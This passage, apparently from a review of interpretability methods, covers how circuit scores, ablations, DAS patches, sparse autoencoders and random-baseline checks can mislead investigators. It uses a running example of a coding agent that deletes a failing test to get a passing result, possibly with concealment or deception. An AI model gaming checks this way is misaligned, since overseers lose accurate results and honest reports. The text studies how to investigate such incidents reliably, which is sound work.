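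The team found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. When the task was to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying one attention head left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages the model hadn't trained on. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap. One likely reason for the gap in other languages is that a direction that barely varies on familiar data can still be essential on unfamiliar data. The models were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. But incidents often involve unusual inputs, so an explanation tested only on ordinary transcripts may fail on the transcript of the incident.

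### The same circuit with different scores

A circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that seven earlier studies each used a different ablation method. Its main example is a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The researchers who discovered the circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name over the other name.

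Miller and colleagues varied the test in ways that all seemed reasonable. They ablated connections instead of whole components, used activations from another prompt instead of averages, or ablated at every token instead of selected ones. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model prefers the correct name by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 3 and 1. Averaging the points before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

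The circuit found also depends on the type of ablation. Setting a component's output to zero removes everything it contributes, so the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing its output with the average over similar sentences keeps what those sentences have in common, including the need for a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until researchers specify the ablation and the measure.

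They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider the extreme scores largely harmless, because they tend to come from prompts on which the full model barely shows the behaviour. If the model's preference is 0.01 points and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although the two differ by less than a point. Investigators can avoid this confusion by also reporting the difference in points.

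### Finding the circuit again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether an automatic method would find the same circuit twice. They ran it on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using simple language tasks, and compared circuits by the connections they shared:

J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one)

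First they resampled the prompts 100 times, drawing from the original set with repeats allowed. The average J was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their connections. The average was higher for newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799).

Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap between circuits even more. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, on the task of completing a year with a later one, J fell to 0.086 after changes to how the method combined scores across prompts and what it put in place of the ablated activations. One circuit had 28 connections and the other had 10, and they shared only three. Yet they reproduced the model's answers about equally well, differing from it on 19% and 20% of prompts.

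Some of this instability comes from approximations in the method. Wu and colleagues developed a variant that found circuits at least as consistent when they resampled the data. But when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the effects still varied considerably from prompt to prompt. They propose reporting the average J over at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also want researchers to say when a mechanism appears only under certain settings.

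### When wording changes the circuit

Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences in which GPT-2 small had to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This is evidence against the common assumption that a model handles every version of a task in the same way. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. They also describe a patch that, based on the circuit from one sentence, should have encouraged plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs in another sentence.

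*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task that differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

Pooling the data can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which box held which object, the method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined parts of two mechanisms. An investigator who pooled forty incidents in which a model deleted tests might find one "deletion circuit" that combined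 two unrelated causes.

Listing the components may not be enough to tell mechanisms apart. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for single prompts in the task with John and Mary. In GPT-2 small, the same attention head helped produce the answer whichever name came first, but it relied on different signals from earlier layers depending on the order. The circuits in GPT-2 small depended mainly on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M depended more on the wording of the prompt.

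Not every rewording matters, however. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, in models that rate sentences, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did. In Méloux and colleagues' study, paraphrasing changed the circuit less than resampling did. Wu and colleagues may have found larger effects because they used different sentence templates, and Rai and colleagues because they sometimes changed the difficulty or subject. Investigators can't assume that either result holds for their own incident, but they can reword the transcript and rerun the analysis.

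### How many prompts did the investigators try?

Suppose a false pattern, such as a "concealment" feature that seems to explain a deletion, appears by chance on 5% of prompts. If investigators try 20 independent prompts, the probability of finding it at least once is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A write-up that shows only the successful prompt would look the same as one about a real mechanism. Investigators can leave out the other prompts without being dishonest, because those who expect concealment may find the successful prompt's transcript the clearest. The twenty attempts could also be four contrasts, each tried at five layers. Related attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the probability of at least one success below 64%, though never below 5%.

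A count of all the prompts tried would let readers judge the result. Chance alone would produce one success in 20 on average, but almost never 15. For this reason, it is useful that Anthropic's researchers estimated that about a quarter of their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight.

Held-out prompts, which the investigators set aside before looking for a pattern, provide a stronger test. A false pattern that appears on 5% of prompts would appear on both of two independent held-out prompts only 0.05², or 0.25%, of the time. But if the held-out prompts use the same template as the others, success on them shows only that the explanation works for that template. For the coding agent, the held-out set should include differently worded tasks and, if possible, other incidents.

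Single examples are still useful. One prompt can prove that a model can do something, suggest a hypothesis, or show readers how a method works in detail that an average would hide. Investigators who have only one transcript also have to explain it, whether or not it is typical. But a selected example misleads readers when they take it as evidence of how often something happens. Ronge and colleagues guarded against this with their caveat about the coffee and coffin examples, and incident investigators could do the same in one sentence: "We examined 20 transcripts, found this pattern in six, and show the clearest one."

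## If changing an internal component changes the behaviour, is the explanation true?

Researchers who doubt a feature's label or an attribution graph usually change something inside the model and check whether its behaviour changes too, as in the experiment that changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A successful test shows that a component can affect the behaviour. An incident report makes the stronger claim that the component did affect it in the run that went wrong, and the test can succeed even when that claim is false.

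### Why researchers trust interventions

A direction may be highly active whenever the coding agent deletes a test without causing the deletion. The note about the unreliable test could activate the direction and separately lead to the deletion. Patching can settle this where watching more runs can't, because investigators change the activation along the direction while leaving the note in place.

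A framework called causal abstraction extends this idea to whole explanations. Investigators write the explanation as a short algorithm with an intermediate variable:

```
U = has the agent read that the test is unreliable?
if U: delete the test; otherwise: edit the code
```

Researchers take a pair of runs and copy the value of the variable U from one run of the algorithm into the other. They do the same in the network with the part of the activation that supposedly represents U. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the algorithm and the network then give the same output.

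Investigators also have to find the part of the activation that represents U. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, trains a direction until patching along it produces the outputs the algorithm predicts. But the training optimizes only for the effect of the patch, so DAS can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

### A patch that opens an unused route

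Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how changing an internal component can change the behaviour even when the explanation is false. Suppose a model's activation has two directions at right angles, u₁ and u₂. Its value along u₁ tracks the concept, but nothing later in the model depends on that value. Changing its value along u₂ can change the output, but that value is 0 in every ordinary run.

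In the coding agent, let u₁ be +1 if the agent has read the note and −1 if it hasn't. The score for "delete" minus the score for "edit" is:

D = 2 + 4u₂

The 2 comes from elsewhere in the model. In the incident u₁ = +1 and u₂ = 0, so D = 2 and the agent deletes the test. Now suppose DAS picks the direction halfway between the two, v = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. The value along v is 1/√2 in the incident and −1/√2 in a run without the note. Patching along v from that run into the incident gives:

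(1, 0) + (−1/√2 − 1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

So u₁ is now 0 and u₂ is −1. D falls to −2, and the agent edits the code. The investigators would conclude that v represents the note's message and that this caused the deletion. In fact, the patch converted a difference in u₁ into a change in u₂, which never happens in an ordinary run. Other patches between the same two runs have no effect:

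| Copied from the run without the note | u₁ and u₂ afterwards | D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| u₁ only | −1 and 0 | 2 |
| u₂ only | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| The whole activation | −1 and 0 | 2 |
| The value along v | 0 and −1 | −2 |

### Finding the illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. They ran DAS on the numbers inside that block and on the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer.

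They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell:

fall = 1 − (preference after the patch) / (preference before)

Above 100%, the patch reverses the preference on average. The team then repeated each patch without the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation. (For the residual stream, this meant the part that three key attention heads ignore.)

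| What the researchers patched | Inside the layer 8 MLP block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. Patching the whole block made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected of a faithful direction.

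This illusion can easily arise in MLP blocks. The last step of this one turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the input dimensions to that step have no effect on the block's output. The DAS directions also worked on held-out sentences with different names, objects and templates, so the usual check for overfitting would not have exposed the problem. The team even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP block that lies between two components exchanging information. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because all the information passed between layers goes through it.

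The researchers found the same pattern when they made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may help explain why editing a fact can work in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling these results illusions. They argue that a concept naturally affects many directions, including some that later layers don't use, so a faithful direction can also have an unused part.

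They demonstrate this with Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which copies a number x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Here h₃ carries the signal. But raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output y unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction has no effect on y. Wu and colleagues removed this part and patched from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The output rose only to 1.8, whereas patching the full h₃ direction raised it to 5. Makelov and colleagues' test would therefore classify even the correct direction as an illusion.

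The figure of 1.8 depends on scaling, because removing part of a direction shortens it and weakens the patch. If the remaining part is scaled back to length 1, which is how Makelov and colleagues define a patch, the output reaches 5. But it also reaches 5 for the illusory direction, (h₁ + h₂)/√2, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network with either scaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, since rotating the coordinates swaps the directions' roles.

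Wu and colleagues also question the experiments because the patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. They note that if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half, yet the answer stays the same. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2's preference in these sentences averaged 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is about 1.6 logits and cuts the odds of the correct name by a factor of five. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to the answer, and that three with effects this large would change it.

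The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. The team trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction only has to return the other run's answer, so we learn nothing interesting from it about how the model recalls facts.

Despite this disagreement, the teams' measurements are similar. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, the direction in the residual stream had an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%, compared with 4% in the MLP block.

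### What remains in dispute

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation of the same results, in which the patch reveals real structure in the network. In this interpretation, the directions (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 both track the concept but push the output in opposite ways. Their effects cancel in ordinary runs, but not when only one direction is patched. They think this interpretation is less likely, because strong effects would have to cancel almost exactly in one MLP block after another.

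The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, observe that Wu and colleagues defend DAS partly because its explanations let people predict and control the model, whatever route the patch uses. An engineer who only wants to stop deletions might accept this defence, but an investigator who has to say whether the note caused the deletion can't, because v would stop the deletion even if the note had nothing to do with it.

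*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares patches along learned directions with patches of the whole activation at the same place. A large gap is a warning sign, as in the MLP block, where the effect was 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole activation. However, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than the whole activation, so a moderate gap doesn't prove that a direction is illusory.

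### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates inputs by some concept with a causally unrelated direction that steers the output. Unlike with u₁ and u₂, the model can normally use both directions, as long as it uses them for different things.

To see how a search finds such a pair, write a patch from a source run into an activation h as:

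h_new = h + (r · (h_source − h)) × w

The patch measures the difference between the runs along r and adds it along w. Standard DAS allows only rotations, so r and w must be the same unit vector. This is why v had to be a compromise between u₁ and u₂. A general linear map requires only that r · w = 1, so the patch can measure along one direction and make the change along another. With r = u₁ and w = u₁ + 2u₂, the patch in the coding agent gives (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 2) = (−1, −4). This changes the output four times as much as the patch along v does.

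Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map of this kind can pass the interchange test perfectly if one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and each group of inputs is tightly clustered. Without the clustering, a patch strong enough to change the output between groups might also change it within a group. They also proved a version for rotations, with stricter conditions.

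The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions. In Pythia-1B, the researchers trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". English has no such rule, but the patches strongly affected the model's output on held-out sentences.

The second task was more realistic. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent the carried 1 separately. Researchers had proposed this, but searches using rotations hadn't found such a feature. A search using the more flexible map did find one, and patching it from 18 + 11, which has no carry, could change the answer from 91 to 81. Someone who looked only at the success rate would probably have announced that they had found the carry feature.

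Several checks suggested otherwise. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In subject-verb agreement, where the explanation was faithful, the two directions could line up. Removing both dimensions found by the map reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Sutter and colleagues caution that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal. The most convincing check trained new maps to change the answer by other amounts when there was a carry. For every amount from 1 to 10, the patches worked at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying does not change an answer by 7, so the success with 10 was weak evidence for the explanation.

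In another test on Llama, the topic of a review (food or entertainment) controlled whether the model called it positive or negative. On held-out words, patching between topics made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The researchers also found the gender feature in other models, and they think parasite features are probably pervasive because the conditions for them are easy to meet, but they haven't measured how often published features are parasitic. The danger is greatest when a false explanation sounds reasonable, and few people would believe a rule that links gender to plural verbs.

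Sutter and colleagues don't recommend giving up flexible maps, because a model may represent some concepts in ways that rotations can't capture. They want researchers to check whether each apparent pathway is parasitic. For the coding agent, investigators could train a second map in which the note controls something irrelevant, such as whether the agent's next comment is in French. If the second map works as well as the first, the investigators have little reason to believe that the note normally controls deletion.

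### When the map does the computing

Nonlinear maps make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

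These assumptions are fairly mild, although some can fail in real models. Because each activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can in effect recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that produces that answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

The team also tested Pythia models with random weights, which can't work out who receives the mango in a sentence about Juana and Kristi. With a nonlinear map, these models still reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that solves the task. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the maps' training, so the maps had partly memorised the names. Testing with new names is therefore a useful check here, but it wouldn't have exposed the illusion in GPT-2's MLP block.

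One remedy is to allow only linear maps, since the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the largest model the team tested, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress on the task much more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did. But this assumes that the model represents the relevant concepts linearly, and researchers have found exceptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be and recommend judging each case separately. The later work on parasite features shows that linear maps need checking too.

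### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even with a strict test, more than one explanation can pass. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Two ways to compute it are:

```
A:  (a or b) and not (a and b)
B:  (a and not b) or (b and not a)
```

When both inputs are true, A's two bracketed expressions are both true and B's are both false, yet both programs return "false". The programs are therefore incompatible accounts of what happens inside the network.

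The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also searched the network for places that matched either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

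The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

Large language models learn far more tasks than these networks, which might leave fewer valid explanations for each task. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to larger models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why. In the earlier comparison, two Llama circuits shared only three connections but reproduced the model's answers about equally well, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear entirely.

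Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject an explanation because it needs one more component. They suggest using stricter tests that also require justification for what an explanation leaves out, or combining several kinds of evidence. They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each is useful.

That view suits an incident investigation if all the remaining explanations lead to the same repair. If one explanation attributes the deletion to the note about the unreliable test and another attributes it to the demand for a passing test, the investigators need a case in which the two predict different behaviour. They could keep the demand, remove the note from the prompt itself, and count how often the agent still deletes the test.

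## Would the methods find a mechanism where there is none?

An explanation can pass many tests and still come from the method instead of the model. To check for this, researchers apply the method to something that lacks the kind of mechanism they are looking for, such as a language model with random weights. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, then a convincing explanation of a trained model is weak evidence that the mechanism exists. Neuroscientists ran into this problem before AI researchers.

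### A dead salmon and 130,000 tests

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during a task with its signal at rest. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe doing this with a dead salmon. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling.

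They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce a signal that strong in fewer than one test in 1,000, and they ignored clusters of fewer than three voxels. With these thresholds, they found a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them should pass this threshold from noise alone. Bennett and colleagues then tried two corrections for the number of tests, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Neither left any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. All the major software packages offered such corrections, but only 60% to 75% of the 2008 studies in the five journals the team checked had used them.

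Investigators with an SAE face the same problem. Suppose they have ten transcripts, five in which the coding agent deleted the test and five in which it didn't, and a dictionary of 65,536 features. Suppose also that no feature is related to deletion, and that each has a one-half chance of appearing in any given transcript. The chance that a feature appears in all five transcripts with a deletion and none of the others is 1/2¹⁰. The investigators should expect 65,536/1,024 = 64 features that fit perfectly, and a few may well have labels that sound relevant.

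### Selecting and testing on the same data

If the investigators test the 64 features on the same ten transcripts, the features will predict deletion with 100% accuracy, but on ten new transcripts the accuracy would be about 50%.

In 2009 Vul and colleagues criticised fMRI studies for a mistake of this kind. As Bennett and colleagues explain, researchers selected voxels because their activity correlated highly with some measure, then reported the correlation for those same voxels. Some voxels had passed the selection partly because of noise, so the reported correlation was too high. Correcting for multiple comparisons limits the number of false positives, but it doesn't stop selection from exaggerating the effects.

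*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls the practice double dipping. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation by Kriegeskorte in which conditions A and B have exactly the same effect. Picking a brain region because it responds more to A than to a third condition, then comparing A with B in the same data, produces a false but statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The difference disappears when the region is picked using separate data.

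The mistake was common even in leading journals. Begley's *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* reports that Kriegeskorte's team found double dipping in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five of these journals had published the previous year.

### Faulty corrections and flexible analysts

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, in *Cluster failure* (2016), tested whether the standard corrections worked. They took scans of people at rest and ran 3 million group analyses as if the people had been performing a task. Any activity the software linked to this imaginary task was a false positive, and at most 5% of analyses should have contained one. Three popular packages stayed within this limit when they tested single voxels but exceeded it when they tested clusters.

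*Cluster failure* also stated that its results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question, which led to headlines about the whole field. According to Discover's *Cluster Failure*, Nichols later explained that 40,000 was the total number of fMRI studies, not the number of invalid ones. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), the team changed the wording to "a number of fMRI studies" and pointed to weakly significant results as the main concern. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) added that the error rates depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample the scans.

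Competent analysts can also disagree about the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people and asked each team nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was active. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their answers differed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several analyses of the same data and reporting them all.

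Agreement isn't always poor. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar exercise with another brain-imaging method, in which at least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses. But a reader who sees only one analysis, or an incident report from only one team, can't tell whether other teams would have reached the same answer.

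### Reverse inference

Real activity can also lead researchers to a false explanation. Suppose earlier studies found a brain region active during fear. Researchers then see the same region active while people make moral judgements, and conclude that those people were afraid. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), citing a 2006 paper by Russell Poldrack, explains that a single brain system can serve more than one mental function.

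The earlier studies show how often fear activates the region. To judge how likely it is that activity there indicates fear, the researchers also need to know how often other mental states activate it.

Investigators make the same inference when they see an active "deception" feature and conclude that the coding agent meant to deceive its user. Fiction or an honest mistake may also activate the feature. Investigators can check this more easily than neuroscientists can, because they can run the model on thousands of transcripts without deception and see how often the feature activates.

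### A microprocessor under the neuroscientist's tools

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They worked with a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 of its transistors. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often using an arithmetic unit to combine numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

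Neuroscientists often study a brain area by finding out what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording imitated such lesion studies by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for another 200, and only one game for another 186. The usual reading of this result would be that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors.

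It has neither. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Whether a game needs a particular transistor can depend on the numbers the game happens to process. Suppose one game adds 7 and 1 while it starts up, and another adds 4 and 1:

```
0111 + 0001 = 1000
0100 + 0001 = 0101
```

Only the first sum carries a digit into the leftmost place. A fault in the circuit for that carry would stop the first game and leave the second unharmed, although the circuit isn't specific to either game. The lesion experiment would show that the first game needs the circuit, but researchers would be wrong to infer that the circuit is specifically for that game. Investigators who stop the coding agent's deletions by ablating a feature could make the same mistake if the feature does something equally general.

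Jonas and Kording also looked at tuning, which is how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees or does. They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a firing, and plotted the rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, much as some neurons do. But none of the five in the published examples is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The pattern probably arose because different stages of a game show different pictures and make the chip do different work.

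Some of the other analyses found real structure. One compressed all the transistors' activity into six signals, some of which followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these signals because they already knew the chip's design, and they learned little from the match about how the chip processes information. Another analysis estimated which parts of the chip influence which others. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

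Critics can object that a chip is very unlike a brain. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors do, and often work in parallel. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Brain areas may be more specialised than transistors, in which case researchers would learn more from lesions and tuning curves. Jonas and Kording accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but they argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It is deterministic, it has only one type of transistor, and researchers can run any experiment on it. They therefore see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

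The choice of behaviours is also open to criticism, because starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording say lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. A language model has some of the chip's advantages, since researchers can rerun it and change any number inside it. Its features may also be more specialised than transistors, but nobody has a design document to check them against. The experiment shows that ablations can mislead investigators even when they have complete data and perfect control, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

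### Labelled features in random networks

Adebayo and colleagues applied this kind of check to AI in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such maps can still look plausible after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything the network had learned.

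Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) repeated the check with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They took 100 features from each SAE, had a language model label them, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

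The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped for the largest model but differed more for smaller models. A control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector scored close to chance. The randomised models were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the SAEs reconstructed their activations.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles a given word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a direction that corresponds to "tasks", for example, and the resulting feature is easy to label. Another feature from a randomised model activated on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the examples shared only a string of letters.

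Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activate a feature:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation. H is 0 for a feature that activates only on "tasks", and 3 for one that activates equally on eight tokens. In trained models H rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and didn't show the same rise. Some features of the trained model activated on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well, while in randomised models the labels generally scored worse as features activated on more tokens.

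### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model as it was and randomised part of the SAE. They used three baselines:

- The **frozen decoder** has a dictionary of random directions that never change, but training still determines when to use each one.
- The **frozen encoder** responds to random patterns in the activations, but training still sets the thresholds and the dictionary.
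- The **soft-frozen decoder** starts with random directions and can adjust them, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The scores below are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token. To test concept detection, the researchers took the single feature most associated with a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a simple classifier on it. Guessing would score 0.5. To test editing, they changed feature values to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

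| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The labels also scored almost equally well, averaging 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7.

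Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. That is somewhat too strong. The closest score for concept detection comes from the frozen decoder and the closest for editing from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline does equally well on everything. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing. (With only three training runs per version, the tests could easily have missed smaller differences.)

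The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a new direction learned during training. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits that component to 0.31, lowered the editing score to 0.681 and the concept detection score to 0.637. Most of the performance therefore remains even when training can change the directions very little.

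The editing results for layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B are less informative. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails to change the fact but leaves everything else alone. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and one frozen SAE for Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance. A near tie at this level probably means that none of the SAEs edited much.

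Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary partly explains the concept detection results. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, as some voxels did with the photographs shown to the salmon.

### What random baselines don't show

A score that fails to separate trained models from random ones is little evidence about the features in either, so these results don't show that the features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs fail to capture what trained models have learned, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

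An SAE that finds an interpretable feature in a random network may be describing the network correctly, because even a random network gives different words different activations, and the SAE may find one direction per word. But it would be wrong to present that feature as something the network learned. The frozen SAEs, by contrast, were applied to a trained model, so their success partly reflects real information in its activations.

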